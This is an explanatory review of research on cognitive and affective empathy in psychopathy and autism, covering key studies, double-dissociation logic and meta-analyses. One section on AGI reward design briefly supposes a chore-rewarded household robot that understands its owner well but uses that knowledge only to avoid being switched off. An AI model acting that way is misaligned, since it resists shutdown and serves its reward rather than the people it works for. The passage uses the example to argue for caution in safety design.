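# Cognitive and Affective Empathy in Psychopathy and Autism, and Their Use in Designing AGI Social Drives

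## The components of empathy and the two conditions

Psychologists commonly divide empathy into two components. Cognitive empathy is working out what another person thinks, wants or feels. Affective empathy covers the emotional responses that the other person's state sets off. Clinicians and researchers have linked psychopathy and autism to difficulties with empathy more than any other conditions. A common claim is that people high in psychopathic traits understand others but care little about them, while autistic people care about others but find them hard to read. Some artificial intelligence (AI) researchers are interested in the same division because it bears on whether a machine could understand people very well and still have no motive to treat them well.

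### One friend, four responses

Suppose a friend at work starts crying and says she is about to lose her job. In *These Things Called Empathy*, the social psychologist Batson (2011) used a nearly identical case to distinguish eight psychological states that researchers call empathy. Four of them are enough here.

A colleague who listens to her may work out that she is hurt and a little scared, partly from her tears but mostly from what she says. This is cognitive empathy, also called mental-state inference or theory of mind.

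The colleague may start to feel hurt and scared too. This is affect sharing, which means coming to feel something like what the other person feels. Singer (2025), in *A neuroscience perspective on the plasticity of the social and relational brain*, uses "empathy" only when people know that the shared feeling came from someone else, and "emotional contagion" when they don't. Affect sharing can be hard to demonstrate. In a 1976 experiment, Sagi and Hoffman played recordings to babies one or two days old, who cried more at another infant's cry than at a synthetic one. Many readers took this as inborn affect sharing, but Batson points out that the babies were about an hour from their next feed, and that crying when another infant cries could be competition for food or comfort.

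Empathic concern means being motivated by the other person's welfare. The colleague feels sorry for her and wants things to go better for her, and can do so without feeling any fear. Concern requires some belief about her state, but Batson notes that the belief need not be accurate. If it is wrong, the colleague's help will probably not meet her needs.

Finally, the colleague may remember talk of job cuts in other departments too, and become anxious. This self-focused discomfort at another's suffering is called personal distress. It can lead to helping, but leaving the room relieves it just as well. Batson cites a finding that shows why it matters to distinguish personal distress from sympathy. Parents at high risk of abusing a child report distress at a crying infant more often than other parents do, while low-risk parents report more sympathy.

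Affective empathy includes affect sharing, empathic concern and personal distress, so saying that a group "lacks affective empathy" could mean any of three things. The Interpersonal Reactivity Index, a 28-item self-report questionnaire, partly separates them, with scales for perspective taking, empathic concern, personal distress and a tendency to identify with fictional characters. *Self-oriented affective empathy is associated with increased negative affect* reports results from 259 people on the first three scales. Concern correlated at 0.33 with personal distress and at 0.32 with perspective taking, and distress correlated at −0.12 with perspective taking. These correlations are weak enough to suggest that the scales measure different things. However, the scales are imprecise. For example, the personal distress item "Being in a tense emotional situation scares me" doesn't mention another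 person's suffering. Performance tasks also suggest that the components of empathy are distinct. Singer reports no significant correlation, across individuals, between how strongly people empathise and how well they infer mental states.

### Psychopathic traits and autism

Psychopathic traits are callousness, shallow emotion, manipulation and, in some definitions, antisocial behaviour. *The relationship between psychopathy and autism* (Maguire, Warman and colleagues, 2024), a systematic review of 36 studies, estimates the prevalence of psychopathy at about 4.5% of the general population, with a higher rate among offenders. In prisons and clinics, researchers usually use Robert Hare's Psychopathy Checklist, which a trained rater scores from an interview and case files. For people outside the justice system, they can use self-report forms such as the Psychopathic Personality Inventory. Psychopathy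 is a narrower category than antisocial behaviour. *Responding to the emotions of others* (Blair, 2005) estimates that perhaps a quarter of people who meet the criteria for conduct disorder or antisocial personality disorder also meet those for psychopathy.

Clinicians do not diagnose psychopathy in children because children are still developing. Researchers instead refer to callous-unemotional traits, the part of psychopathy that involves callousness and low guilt. They most often measure these traits with the Inventory of Callous-Unemotional Traits, which a parent, a teacher or the young person fills in.

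Autism is a neurodevelopmental condition marked by differences in social communication and by restricted or repetitive behaviour and interests. Maguire and colleagues give a prevalence of about one in 100. Many autistic people prefer "autistic person" to "person with autism", and many object to the older literature's description of autism in terms of deficits. The most reliable way to identify autism for research combines a clinical diagnosis with the Autism Diagnostic Observation Schedule, in which an examiner observes the person in set social situations, and the Autism Diagnostic Interview, which a parent or carer answers. Many studies instead accept an existing diagnosis without checking it, or measure autistic traits by questionnaire.

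Autistic and psychopathic traits vary by degree, and people with no diagnosis have them to some extent. *Patterns of Contagious Yawning and Itching Differ Amongst Adults With Autistic Traits* (Helt, Sorensen and colleagues, 2021) reports that 97 American college students scored from 4 to 34 on the 50-item Autism-Spectrum Quotient and from 27 to 88 on the Psychopathic Personality Inventory. A high score on either test is not a diagnosis, and results from students may not apply to people with a diagnosis.

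The two conditions can also occur together. Maguire and colleagues reviewed a study in which Leno and colleagues assessed 211 autistic young people and found that 22% scored above a cut-off for callous-unemotional traits that about 6% of the general population should exceed. The questionnaire may account for some of the difference, because a parent who reports that a child seldom shows feelings could be describing either callousness or an autistic way of expressing emotion. Maguire and colleagues call for better methods of identifying psychopathic traits in autistic people.

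### Where the contrast comes from

The standard form of the contrast comes from Blair's 2005 review. He argued that empathy is a loose collection of partly separable brain systems, which he sorted into three types: cognitive empathy, "motor empathy" (automatic mimicry of another's face, voice and posture) and "emotional empathy", by which he mainly meant the response to emotional displays such as a frightened face. He then assessed psychopathy and autism on all three.

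In three of the four studies Blair reviewed, people with psychopathy had no difficulty on theory-of-mind measures, and the fourth used a rating scale that is not a typical measure. However, adults with psychopathy and children with psychopathic tendencies had weaker autonomic reactions, such as changes in skin conductance, to other people's sadness. Nearly every study also found them worse at recognising fearful expressions, but none found difficulty with happy, angry or surprised ones. Blair traced this pattern to the amygdala, a structure deep in the temporal lobe that helps attach good or bad value to events. In his account, most people experience a sad or frightened face as a mild punishment. A child who makes another child cry finds the crying unpleasant and learns to avoid whatever caused it. Pointing to the victim's distress is therefore less effective in socialising a child who does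 not find crying unpleasant.

Blair was more guarded about autism than later summaries suggest. He considered the difficulties with theory of mind well established, and inferred difficulties with motor empathy from studies of imitation. About emotional empathy he wrote only that the evidence for any impairment was weak, which does not show that affective empathy is intact. Studies that matched children for verbal mental age usually found that autistic children named facial expressions as well as other children did. They had trouble mainly with emotions such as embarrassment, where recognizing the emotion requires understanding what someone is thinking. In 2008 Blair restated the contrast and drew a similar division within the amygdala's functions, separating its role in learning from reward and punishment from its role in other aspects of social cognition.

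This evidence calls for caution for two reasons. First, Hare's criteria for psychopathy include a lack of empathy, so a finding that people with psychopathy report little concern for others is partly true by definition. The skin-conductance results are stronger evidence because they do not depend on self-report. Second, naming a fearful face is a cognitive task by the definitions above. Blair counted it under emotional empathy because he thought the emotional response helps the observer name the expression correctly. He may be right, but some of the evidence for an affective difficulty in psychopathy is equally good evidence for a small cognitive one.

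The psychologist Adam Smith (not the eighteenth-century economist) went further than Blair. In 2006 he argued that natural selection would have favoured separable systems for cognitive and emotional empathy, since a person sometimes gains by using one without the other. Deceiving a rival requires understanding the rival's mind while suppressing some fellow feeling, and a parent benefits from reacting to a child's cry before working out its cause. Smith reasoned that if the systems are separable, each could be high or low on its own, and all four combinations should occur as developmental conditions. He matched low cognitive and high emotional empathy to autism, the reverse to antisocial personality disorder, low levels of both to schizoid personality disorder and some cases of autism, and high levels of both to Williams syndrome, a genetic condition marked by unusual sociability.

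Smith (2009) developed the first of these pairings in *The Empathy Imbalance Hypothesis of Autism*. He proposed that autistic people have less cognitive empathy than others but more emotional empathy, at least of the direct kind that a face or voice triggers without inference. On this account, they feel other people's emotions strongly without understanding them well, which is unpleasant, and an autistic child may learn to look away or retreat into routine to reduce the stimulation. To an observer, the child would seem indifferent. Smith's evidence included reports of high personal distress among adults with Asperger syndrome (now diagnosed as autism), stronger facial muscle responses to happy and fearful faces, and autistic people's own accounts of finding eye contact painful.

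Nearly all of this evidence concerns affect sharing and personal distress, and little of it concerns empathic concern. Being overwhelmed by another person's pain does not in itself make someone more motivated to help. The hypothesis is also hard to test. If strong feeling leads to avoidance, then a strong response to a distressed face supports the hypothesis, and a weak response can be explained as looking away. Smith proposed a sharper test, a version of the Stroop task that would measure how much emotional pictures interfere with naming colours. His comparison group is also wider than Blair's, because most people with antisocial personality disorder do not have psychopathy.

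The contrast has since become standard in reviews, usually in Blair's milder version. Singer repeats it but adds that affective empathy in autism looks typical once researchers account for alexithymia, which is difficulty identifying and describing one's own emotions. Maguire and colleagues found that studies of adults and of autistic children fitted the pattern, but the results for children with callous-unemotional traits were less clear.

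### Single and double dissociation

Blair wrote that the difficulties in the two conditions "doubly dissociate", a term from neuropsychology. In a single dissociation, one group has trouble with task A but not with task B. Suppose autistic participants do worse than a comparison group at inferring what a story character believes, but respond typically to the character's distress. The two tasks may draw on different abilities, or the belief task may simply be harder, so that a mild general difficulty would appear there first.

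A double dissociation adds a second group with the opposite pattern.

| Group | Inferring what someone thinks | Responding to someone's distress |
|---|---|---|
| Autistic people | Difficulty | No clear difficulty |
| People high in psychopathic traits | No clear difficulty | Difficulty |

Task difficulty can no longer explain the results. Suppose both tasks depend on a single ability, which autistic participants have at level *a* and participants high in psychopathic traits have at level *p*, and that success takes at least *c* on the cognitive task and *e* on the affective one. The top row requires *e* ≤ *a* < *c*, which makes the cognitive task harder, while the bottom row requires *c* ≤ *p* < *e*, which makes the affective task harder. Both cannot be true, so the tasks must involve at least two abilities.

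The argument depends on every cell of the table being correct. Two of the four are "no clear difficulty", and a small study will often miss a difficulty that exists. Both groups should also take the same tasks, as they did when Jones and colleagues tested boys, but Blair had to assemble his table from separate studies that used different tasks. The argument also assumes that more of an ability never makes performance worse. Smith's hypothesis contradicts this, since he thinks that too much emotional response can make people turn away and so look unresponsive. Even a perfect double dissociation would establish only that either ability can be impaired without the other. The two may still share brain regions (Blair thought that all his forms of empathy relied on the superior temporal cortex) and may normally work together.

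### Reward functions and learned models

The same question arises for a reinforcement-learning agent, a program that acts, receives a numerical score for what happens, and adjusts its behaviour to score higher over time. The reward function calculates the score, and so shapes what the agent comes to want. The learned model is what the agent has learned about the world, including the people in it, and it uses this model to predict what will happen next. Suppose a household robot earns points only for finished chores. With experience, its model might predict very accurately that the owner will be upset over a broken vase. That prediction would affect the robot's choices only if the owner's reaction would interfere with chores, for instance because the owner would switch the robot off. Better prediction would help the robot avoid being switched off, but would not by itself make it care how the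 owner feels.

Anyone who hopes to build an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do most of the intellectual work people do, has to decide where its concern for people will come from. Humans are the obvious place to look, because they are the one known case of general intelligence and most of them care about at least some others. Blair's account translates fairly directly into machine-learning terms. The unpleasantness of a crying face acts like a built-in term in a reward function, while knowledge of why the person is crying belongs to the learned model. Steven Byrnes, an AGI safety researcher, has proposed a roughly similar reward for machines. If understanding and caring are separable in people, a designer cannot assume that a machine that understands people will also care about them, and has reason to build and check each separately. The human evidence can support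 this caution, but it does not settle how to design the machine, because evolution may have joined or separated understanding and caring for reasons that do not apply to machines.

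## Studies that test both conditions on the same tasks

Blair's contrast still had to be tested by giving both groups the same tasks. In *Feeling, caring, knowing*, Jones, Happé and colleagues (2010) say they were the first to do this directly with a range of empathy tasks. Their results support a difference between the two groups, but the table of means fits the paper's conclusion less well than the abstract suggests.

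### Four groups of boys

Jones and colleagues tested 96 boys aged 9 to 16 from mainstream English schools, schools for boys with emotional and behavioural difficulties, and special units for autistic students. Twenty-one boys had high teacher ratings for both conduct problems and callous-unemotional traits, a combination the paper calls "psychopathic tendencies". Another 23 had conduct problems without high callous-unemotional scores, 21 had an autism diagnosis, and 31 comparison boys scored low on both scales. The group with conduct problems alone helps show whether a difference is linked to callousness or to bad behaviour in general.

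To measure caring, the researchers used eight short stories in which each boy imagined acting aggressively towards another boy, either in retaliation or to get something he wanted. He then rated from 1 to 4 how much he would care about outcomes such as being punished or making the other boy feel bad. When the aggression was for gain, boys with psychopathic tendencies said they would care less about the victim's feelings than comparison boys did (p = 0.02), and more about being the boss. They also expected to feel less bad about their own behaviour than autistic boys did. In the retaliation stories, the only group difference that Jones and colleagues report is that boys with psychopathic tendencies said they would care less about being punished.

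The boys also rated how much fear, guilt and other emotions they would feel in situations such as making a quiet girl cry. Boys with psychopathic tendencies expected to feel less fear than comparison boys did. These ratings measure a boy's own fear, so they are evidence about empathy only if people draw on their own fear when they respond to someone else's.

Two tasks measured cognitive empathy. In a false-belief story, a boy hides some chocolate in his bag while a girl is out of sight, and the participant says where the girl thinks it is. The participant then learns that she saw him through a window without his knowing, and says where the boy thinks she will look. The other task used four animations of two triangles that move as if one were, for example, tricking the other. Participants described what happened, and the researchers scored the descriptions on how far they referred to deliberate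 attempts to affect another mind (up to 20 points) and how well they fitted the intended plot (up to 8).

| Group mean | Psychopathic tendencies | Conduct problems only | Comparison | Autistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IQ | 87.0 | 91.3 | 99.8 | 94.3 |
| Callous-unemotional traits | 41.7 | 25.9 | 20.0 | 26.8 |
| Own fear (1–4) | 2.28 | 2.54 | 2.90 | 3.09 |
| Own guilt (1–4) | 2.89 | 3.27 | 3.35 | 3.43 |
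| False-belief story (max. 14) | 14.00 | 13.65 | 13.93 | 13.20 |
| Animations: intentions | 12.26 | 13.16 | 13.75 | 11.19 |
| Animations: fit with plot | 3.95 | 4.26 | 4.42 | 3.93 |

Autistic boys scored significantly lower than comparison boys on the false-belief story and the intentions scale. Boys with psychopathic tendencies did not differ significantly from comparison boys on either, and boys with conduct problems alone did not differ from comparison boys on any measure. Jones and colleagues concluded that psychopathic tendencies involve difficulty resonating with other people's distress, while autism involves difficulty knowing what other people think.

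Usefully, the emotion and aggression tasks stated what the other person felt, so the boys didn't have to infer it. Otherwise, an autistic boy who missed the victim's feelings would have looked as if he didn't care. Because the feelings were stated, a low rating means that the boy cared less or was more willing to admit not caring. The animations do nearly the reverse, because they require boys to make inferences about triangles they have little reason to care about.

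### Whether understanding was intact

The claim that boys with psychopathic tendencies understand other minds as well as their peers rests on two non-significant results. The false-belief result is weak evidence because the task was so easy that it would detect only a severe difficulty. Every boy in that group who took the task got full marks, the comparison boys scored nearly full marks, and most children can follow the story well before the age of nine.

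The animations were harder, and the boys with psychopathic tendencies did score lower than comparison boys on them. On the intentions scale, the autistic boys scored about 1.0 within-group standard deviations below the comparison boys, and the boys with psychopathic tendencies scored about 0.6 below. These figures are approximate because the degrees of freedom imply that only 81 of the 96 boys were included in this analysis, while the table gives only the full group sizes.

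A difference of 0.6 standard deviations is not trivial, but it wasn't significant because the groups were small and the test corrected for comparing every group with every other. Together, these meant that a difference had to reach roughly 0.75 to 0.8 standard deviations to be significant. An approximate 95% confidence interval, without that correction, runs from about zero to 1.2, so the data are compatible with almost no difficulty and with one as large as the autistic boys'. "Not significantly different" means that the researchers couldn't rule out a difference of zero. To show that an ability is spared, they would have to use equivalence testing to rule out every difference large enough to matter.

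The paper also treats gaps of this size inconsistently. The two groups differed by about 0.7 standard deviations in self-rated guilt, which was not significant either, but Jones and colleagues call this a trend and suggest that the task may have been too insensitive to detect a lack of guilt. They don't interpret the animations result this way, although the same reasoning could apply.

However, a lower animation score does not necessarily reflect difficulty understanding other minds. The boys with psychopathic tendencies averaged 13 IQ points below the comparison boys, and the task requires participants to describe aloud what happened. Jones and colleagues also acknowledge that some boys from the behavioural schools may have had undiagnosed autism, which could have lowered the group's score.

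The evidence that the two groups have different profiles is stronger than the evidence that boys with psychopathic tendencies have intact understanding of other minds. Boys with psychopathic tendencies outscored autistic boys on the false-belief story (p = 0.03), while autistic boys expected to feel worse about hurting someone for gain (p = 0.02). A single general ability would not easily explain why each group did better on one of these measures. But the two groups did not differ significantly on the animations, the only cognitive task that wasn't at ceiling. They were about 0.4 standard deviations apart on the intentions scale and scored almost the same on fit with the plot. The claim that autistic boys' feelings are intact is better supported, since their mean ratings for fear and guilt were slightly above those of comparison boys.

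### Support from other samples

Schwenck, Mergenthaler and colleagues (2012), in *Empathy in children with autism and conduct disorder*, ran a larger comparison in Germany with 55 autistic boys, 70 boys with conduct disorder (36 with high callous-unemotional traits and 34 with low), and 67 controls. The tasks covered emotion recognition, perspective taking, and how strongly films of other people's situations affected the viewer. The autistic boys had difficulty with cognitive empathy, and the boys with high callous-unemotional traits with emotional empathy. Boys with conduct disorder and low callous-unemotional traits did not differ from controls, though they reacted less to the films than the autistic boys did.

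Schwenck and colleagues, a separate team, found the same pattern as Jones and colleagues using different tasks, which supports the Jones result. They assessed autism with the standard interview and observation, while Jones and colleagues relied on existing diagnoses. According to Maguire and colleagues, the boys with high callous-unemotional traits had no trouble recognising emotions either. This counts against Blair's view that a weak response to distress makes distressed faces harder to name. The abilities tested improved with age in every group, so a result from six-year-olds may not hold for teenagers.

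In *Dissecting empathy*, Lockwood, Bird and colleagues (2013) looked for the same pattern in 110 adults aged 18 to 33, recruited without regard to diagnosis. The participants filled in questionnaires on psychopathic and autistic traits and described triangle animations like those Jones and colleagues used. They also looked at emotional faces and rated their own feelings on a scale of nine figures ranging from smiling to sad.

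Psychopathic traits correlated at −0.26 with the response to faces but only −0.05 with animation scores. Autistic traits correlated at −0.10 with the response to faces and −0.21 with animation scores. Because the two sets of traits correlated at 0.24, Lockwood and colleagues entered both into the same regressions, and the pattern hardly changed. It also changed little after they adjusted for alexithymia and IQ, although the p-value for the association between autistic traits and animation scores rose from 0.03 to 0.06.

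All four correlations fit the standard contrast, but they are small. Psychopathic traits account for about 7% of the variation in responses to faces, and autistic traits for about 4% of the variation in animation scores. Finding one correlation significant and another non-significant also does not show that the two differ reliably. Williams's test, which compares two correlations from the same people, gives p-values of about 0.18 for the faces and 0.16 for the animations when applied to the published figures. The sample was therefore too small to show that either kind of trait mattered more than the other for either task.

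The faces task is also ambiguous, because a participant who felt worse on seeing an angry face scored higher on affect sharing even if he felt threatened rather than angry. People who responded more to the faces also tended to describe the triangles better, with a correlation of 0.40 between the tasks. This suggests that the two abilities overlap or that the tasks share other demands, such as attention, though it doesn't rule out separate abilities.

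### Results that do not fit

*An Investigation of Behavioural and Self-Reported Cognitive Empathy Deficits in Adolescents* (Vilas, Reniers and Ludlow, 2021) used a more lifelike task and did not reproduce the contrast. The researchers filmed young adults talking about emotional events in their lives and asked them to rate their own feelings. Adolescents then watched the films and rated, moment by moment, how positive or negative they thought the speaker felt. Their accuracy score was the correlation between their ratings and the speaker's. It averaged 0.57 among typically developing adolescents, 0.53 among autistic adolescents and 0.47 among adolescents with behavioural difficulties, with no significant overall difference. The groups also reported similar affective empathy, but both clinical groups reported lower cognitive empathy than the typically developing group.

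The group with behavioural difficulties had the lowest accuracy, although the standard contrast would predict no difficulty. But this is a weak test of psychopathic traits, because the group had only 17 adolescents, the schools did not supply their diagnoses, and only 8 of 12 scored above a proposed cut-off for high psychopathic traits. Girls also made up 20 of the 27 controls but only 4 of the 27 autistic adolescents, and statistical adjustment may not fully correct for a difference that large.

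Studies of young children challenge the contrast more directly. Georgiou, Demetriou and Fanti (2019), in *Distinct Empathy Profiles in Callous Unemotional and Autistic Traits*, assessed 163 children with an average age of about seven. Callous-unemotional and autistic traits each predicted lower cognitive empathy, and callous-unemotional traits also predicted lower affective empathy. Maguire and colleagues describe a similar result from Pasalich and colleagues, who studied 134 children with conduct problems, most of them even younger. In these samples, children high in callous-unemotional traits seemed both to understand others' feelings less well and to care less about them.

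Age may explain why these results differ from those of Jones and Schwenck, as Maguire and colleagues cite some evidence that boys high in psychopathic traits overcome their cognitive difficulties around puberty. The difference may also come from how empathy was measured. Both studies of young children used a parent questionnaire, the Griffith Empathy Measure, and Maguire and colleagues note evidence that its affective scale lacks construct validity. A parent who sees a child ignore a crying friend can't easily tell whether the child failed to notice or didn't care. However, the cognitive difficulties may not be limited to young children. In *Motor, Emotional, and Cognitive Empathy in Children and Adolescents*, Bons and colleagues (2013) reviewed earlier studies and reported cognitive difficulties in both autism and conduct disorder, a broader category than psychopathy.

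In *Brain responses during empathy in autism and conduct disorder*, Klapwijk and colleagues scanned the brains of 23 autistic boys, 23 boys with conduct disorder and high callous-unemotional traits, and 33 typically developing boys, aged 15 to 19, during the same empathy task. Some of the differences fit the contrast between cognitive difficulties in autism and affective ones in psychopathy. Autistic boys showed weaker responses in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, which the researchers link to cognitive empathy, while boys with conduct disorder showed weaker responses in areas linked to emotional resonance. But both groups showed weaker responses in the amygdala. The amygdala has several functions, so this doesn't establish that both groups felt less, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that reduced amygdala responses to emotion are specific to psychopathy.

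### Not sharing a feeling and not caring about it

Most of these studies treat affective empathy as a single component. In *Feeling, Caring, Knowing Revisited*, Brazil, Kurganov and colleagues (2024) measured affect sharing and empathic concern separately. They gave 884 college students self-report measures of these two components, cognitive empathy, psychopathic traits and autistic traits. They then used a path model to estimate how each component of empathy related to each set of traits, holding the other components constant.

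Psychopathic traits had a unique negative relationship with caring, and autistic traits had one with knowing what others feel. Neither had a unique relationship with feeling what others feel. The same was true of every dimension of psychopathic and autistic traits that the questionnaires measured. If this is right, a lack of empathic concern distinguishes people high in psychopathic traits.

People who share others' feelings often care about them too, so affect sharing could correlate with psychopathic traits on its own but have no unique association with them once the model includes concern. This would explain why Lockwood and colleagues, who did not measure concern separately, found a link between psychopathic traits and the response to faces. Jones and colleagues' vignettes fit Brazil and colleagues' account well, because the boys reported whether they would care about a victim, not whether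 they would feel his distress.

The evidence on affect sharing is still divided. Maguire and colleagues describe a study in which Oliver and colleagues used tasks to measure empathic concern and affect sharing separately in 90 adults. People with more coldhearted traits tended to score lower on both. Brazil and colleagues' larger sample makes their estimates more precise, but callousness and low sympathy still overlap by definition. When autistic people report difficulty reading others, their answers may also reflect what they have been told, or low confidence, as much as their actual performance.

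In all four studies (Jones, Schwenck, Lockwood and Brazil), autism or autistic traits went with lower scores on some measure of cognitive empathy, and none found a reliable reduction in affective empathy specific to autism. All four also linked psychopathic or callous-unemotional traits to some reduction in affective response or concern. The studies provide weaker evidence that cognitive empathy is intact in people high in psychopathic traits. They are also not fully independent, because Essi Viding is an author of both the Jones and Lockwood papers, which share the animation task.

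### When both sets of traits occur together

The contrast is harder to apply to people who have both sets of traits. *Autism spectrum disorder and psychopathy* (Rogers, Viding and colleagues, 2006) studied 28 autistic boys selected for difficult and aggressive behaviour. It examined whether the boys' psychopathic traits were just a severe form of autism or a separate addition to it, which the paper called a "double hit".

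According to Maguire and colleagues' summary, psychopathic traits in this sample were unrelated to the severity of the boys' autistic traits or to their ability to infer mental states. Boys high in callous-unemotional traits were worse than the other autistic boys at recognising sadness. They were also worse at distinguishing moral rules (hitting someone is wrong even if no rule forbids it) from conventions (talking in class is wrong only because a rule forbids it). The two groups recognised fear equally well. This supports the double-hit account, since the boys high in callous-unemotional traits had additional difficulties that researchers associate with psychopathy. But the sample was small and unusual, with 28 boys from one specialised residential school.

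Larger studies suggest that high callous-unemotional scores are fairly common among autistic people, although the estimates vary widely. Carter Leno, Charman and colleagues (2015), in *Callous–unemotional traits in adolescents with autism spectrum disorder*, asked the parents of 92 autistic adolescents to complete a screening questionnaire. Maguire and colleagues report that 51% of the adolescents scored above a cut-off meant to identify the top 6% of the general population. Only 17% of these high scorers had conduct problems, compared with 9% of the low scorers, and the difference was not significant. Because so few high scorers had conduct problems, the ambiguity of parents' reports about emotional expression probably explains part of the 51%.

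Who does the rating also seems to matter. In Jones and colleagues' study, teachers gave the autistic boys higher callous-unemotional scores than the comparison boys, but the researchers had excluded comparison boys with high scores, which exaggerates the gap. When autistic adolescents rated themselves in the study by Vilas and colleagues, their average was almost identical to the controls' (24.7 against 24.3).

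Maguire and colleagues reviewed 36 studies and concluded that callous-unemotional or psychopathic traits are higher on average among autistic people and people high in autistic traits than in the general population. In three samples of children without a diagnosis, these traits correlated with autistic traits at 0.40 to 0.60, although the two highest correlations may be inflated because the researchers selected those samples partly for low empathy. In adults the relationship was generally weaker, and some studies found none. One forensic study found that autistic traits were associated with the unemotional and poorly controlled features of psychopathy but not with its interpersonal features, such as deceit and grandiosity. In a study of 642 pairs of twins, most of the genetic influences on psychopathic tendencies were not shared with autistic traits, which suggests that the traits are largely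 distinct.

Studies disagree about how callous-unemotional and autistic traits combine to affect empathy. Pasalich and colleagues found the lowest affective empathy among children high in both. Pijper and colleagues studied 49 older boys with oppositional or conduct disorder and found that callous-unemotional traits reduced affective empathy less when autistic traits were high. Maguire and colleagues suggest that differences in age, sex and measurement could explain the conflict.

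Co-occurrence also affects how to read the group comparisons. If some autistic participants are high in callous-unemotional traits, they will lower the autistic group's average for concern, and researchers may attribute the result to autism. If some people in a psychopathy group have undiagnosed autism, they will lower that group's average for mental-state inference. Both kinds of mixing make the groups look more alike, so they can't easily explain the contrast that Jones and Schwenck found, but they might explain why some other studies didn't find it. A diagnosis is also a poor guide to any one person's profile. An autistic person may be highly callous or not callous at all, and researchers can only tell by measuring both sets of traits in everyone they test. Lockwood and colleagues did this in a general sample, but repeating it with autistic participants would require a measure of callousness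 that works for them. Maguire and colleagues found that nobody had yet validated the main questionnaires in autistic children.

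## How large the difference is across studies

Researchers have carried out several meta-analyses for each condition, pooling many studies to estimate differences more precisely than small single studies can. The results support a weaker contrast between psychopathy and autism than the one usually described. People high in psychopathic traits score lower than others on both kinds of empathy, with a somewhat larger gap for affective empathy. Autistic people also score lower on both, with a much larger gap for cognitive empathy. All of these gaps depend heavily on how researchers measure empathy.

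The meta-analyses use two statistics. Hedges' g is the difference between two groups' averages divided by their pooled standard deviation, with a small correction for sample size. The correlation r runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two scores rise and fall together.

*Refining the link between psychopathy, antisocial behavior, and empathy* (Campos, Pasion and colleagues, 2022) combined 477 records covering 142,692 people. *No feelings for me, no feelings for you* (Burghart and Mier, 2022) included only adults and measured empathy only with the Interpersonal Reactivity Index, using its perspective-taking scale for cognitive empathy and its empathic concern scale for affective empathy. For autism, *Cognitive and Affective Empathy in Autism Spectrum Disorders* (Fatima and Babu, 2023) combined 35 studies. A minus sign in the table means that a group scored lower than its comparison group,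 or that empathy scores fell as the trait rose.

| Meta-analysis | Group or trait | Statistic | Cognitive empathy | Affective empathy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campos and colleagues | People high in psychopathy | g | −0.22 | −0.40 |
| Campos and colleagues | Antisocial groups | g | −0.43 | −0.11 |
| Campos and colleagues | Callous-affective traits | r | −0.26 to −0.27 | −0.34 to −0.46 |
| Burghart and Mier | Psychopathic traits | r | −0.22 | −0.29 |
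| Fatima and Babu | Autistic people | g | −1.26 | −0.58 |

The g and r values are on different scales, so a g of −0.40 is not the same size of effect as an r of −0.40.

### Modest differences in psychopathy

If scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, these g values mean that a randomly chosen person from the comparison group will score higher than a randomly chosen person high in psychopathy about 61% of the time on affective empathy and about 56% of the time on cognitive empathy. If the groups did not differ, both figures would be 50%. Many people high in psychopathy therefore report or show as much empathy as the average person, at least on the measures researchers use.

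The antisocial groups had the opposite profile, with a larger gap in cognitive empathy. This matters for prison studies because most antisocial people do not meet the criteria for psychopathy. If researchers compare psychopathic prisoners with people who have never been to prison, a low cognitive empathy score could reflect something common among prisoners, such as less schooling. Comparing prisoners high and low in psychopathy largely avoids this problem.

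Burghart and Mier found a smaller difference between the two kinds of empathy. Psychopathic traits had a correlation of −0.29 with empathic concern (95% CI −0.35 to −0.22) and −0.22 with perspective taking (95% CI −0.27 to −0.17), which means they accounted for about 8% and 5% of the variation, respectively. The overlap between the intervals doesn't rule out a real difference, particularly when many of the same samples contribute to both estimates. But a correlation of −0.22 can't be evidence that people high in psychopathic traits have intact perspective taking if a correlation of −0.29 is evidence that they have reduced concern.

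The correlations also varied widely between studies. Burghart and Mier estimated that real differences between studies, rather than chance, accounted for 92% of the variation in the results for concern and 86% for perspective taking. A rough calculation from their published interval suggests that the true correlation with concern could range from about −0.7 to slightly above zero, depending on the population and the psychopathy measure. They found no evidence of publication bias.

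Some of this variation arises because psychopathy questionnaires measure different traits. Burghart and Mier calculated separate correlations for the traits in each of three common questionnaires.

| Trait | Questionnaire | Empathic concern (r) | Perspective taking (r) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meanness | Triarchic Psychopathy Measure | −0.62 | −0.47 |
| Coldheartedness | Psychopathic Personality Inventory | −0.51 | −0.21 |
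| Primary psychopathy | Levenson scale | −0.49 | −0.34 |
| Secondary psychopathy | Levenson scale | −0.23 | −0.32 |
| Disinhibition | Triarchic Psychopathy Measure | −0.17 | −0.30 |
| Self-centred impulsivity | Psychopathic Personality Inventory | −0.11 | −0.19 |
| Boldness | Triarchic Psychopathy Measure | −0.14 | −0.04 |
| Fearless dominance | Psychopathic Personality Inventory | 0.03 | 0.10 |

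The callous traits in the top three rows are linked mainly to low concern. Secondary psychopathy, which combines anxiety with antisocial behaviour, and the two impulsive traits are linked more to low perspective taking, much like Campos and colleagues' antisocial groups. Boldness and fearless dominance, which cover low anxiety and resistance to stress, are only weakly related to either. A total psychopathy score combines all these traits, so two people with the same total could differ greatly in empathy. The familiar picture of a charming manipulator who reads people well fits someone who is both callous and bold, but not someone whose high score comes mostly from impulsiveness.

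Even callous traits are linked to cognitive empathy. Meanness correlates with perspective taking at −0.47, more strongly than any of the impulsive traits do. Campos and colleagues likewise found a clear, though smaller, correlation between callous-affective traits and cognitive empathy.

### Overlapping questions and prison interviews

The correlations between callous traits and concern are partly circular, because the questionnaires for both include questions about caring. Burghart and Mier acknowledge that the true association could be smaller than their estimate because of this overlap.

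Studies that used Hare's Psychopathy Checklist reduce this problem, because only the empathy scores come from the participant's own answers. In these studies the correlations were close to zero. The checklist's interpersonal and affective factor correlated at −0.02 with both concern and perspective taking. Its social deviance factor correlated at 0.02 with concern and −0.08 with perspective taking.

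This result is odd because the rater explicitly judges whether the person lacks empathy. If the rater and the questionnaire were measuring the same thing, their scores should agree at least a little. The offenders, who have a reputation for lying, may have exaggerated their concern for others, in which case the questionnaires miss a real lack of concern. Alternatively, much of the correlation in other studies may exist only because the same person filled in both questionnaires, and people differ in how readily they admit to unattractive qualities.

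Each estimate comes from only six or seven samples, which is too few to settle this. The interval for the correlation between concern and the interpersonal and affective factor runs from −0.29 to 0.26, so a correlation as strong as the overall one is still barely possible. The pooled results are also limited, because most of Burghart and Mier's samples (66 of 87) came from the general population, where few people have clinical psychopathy, and the strong correlations come from self-report questionnaires.

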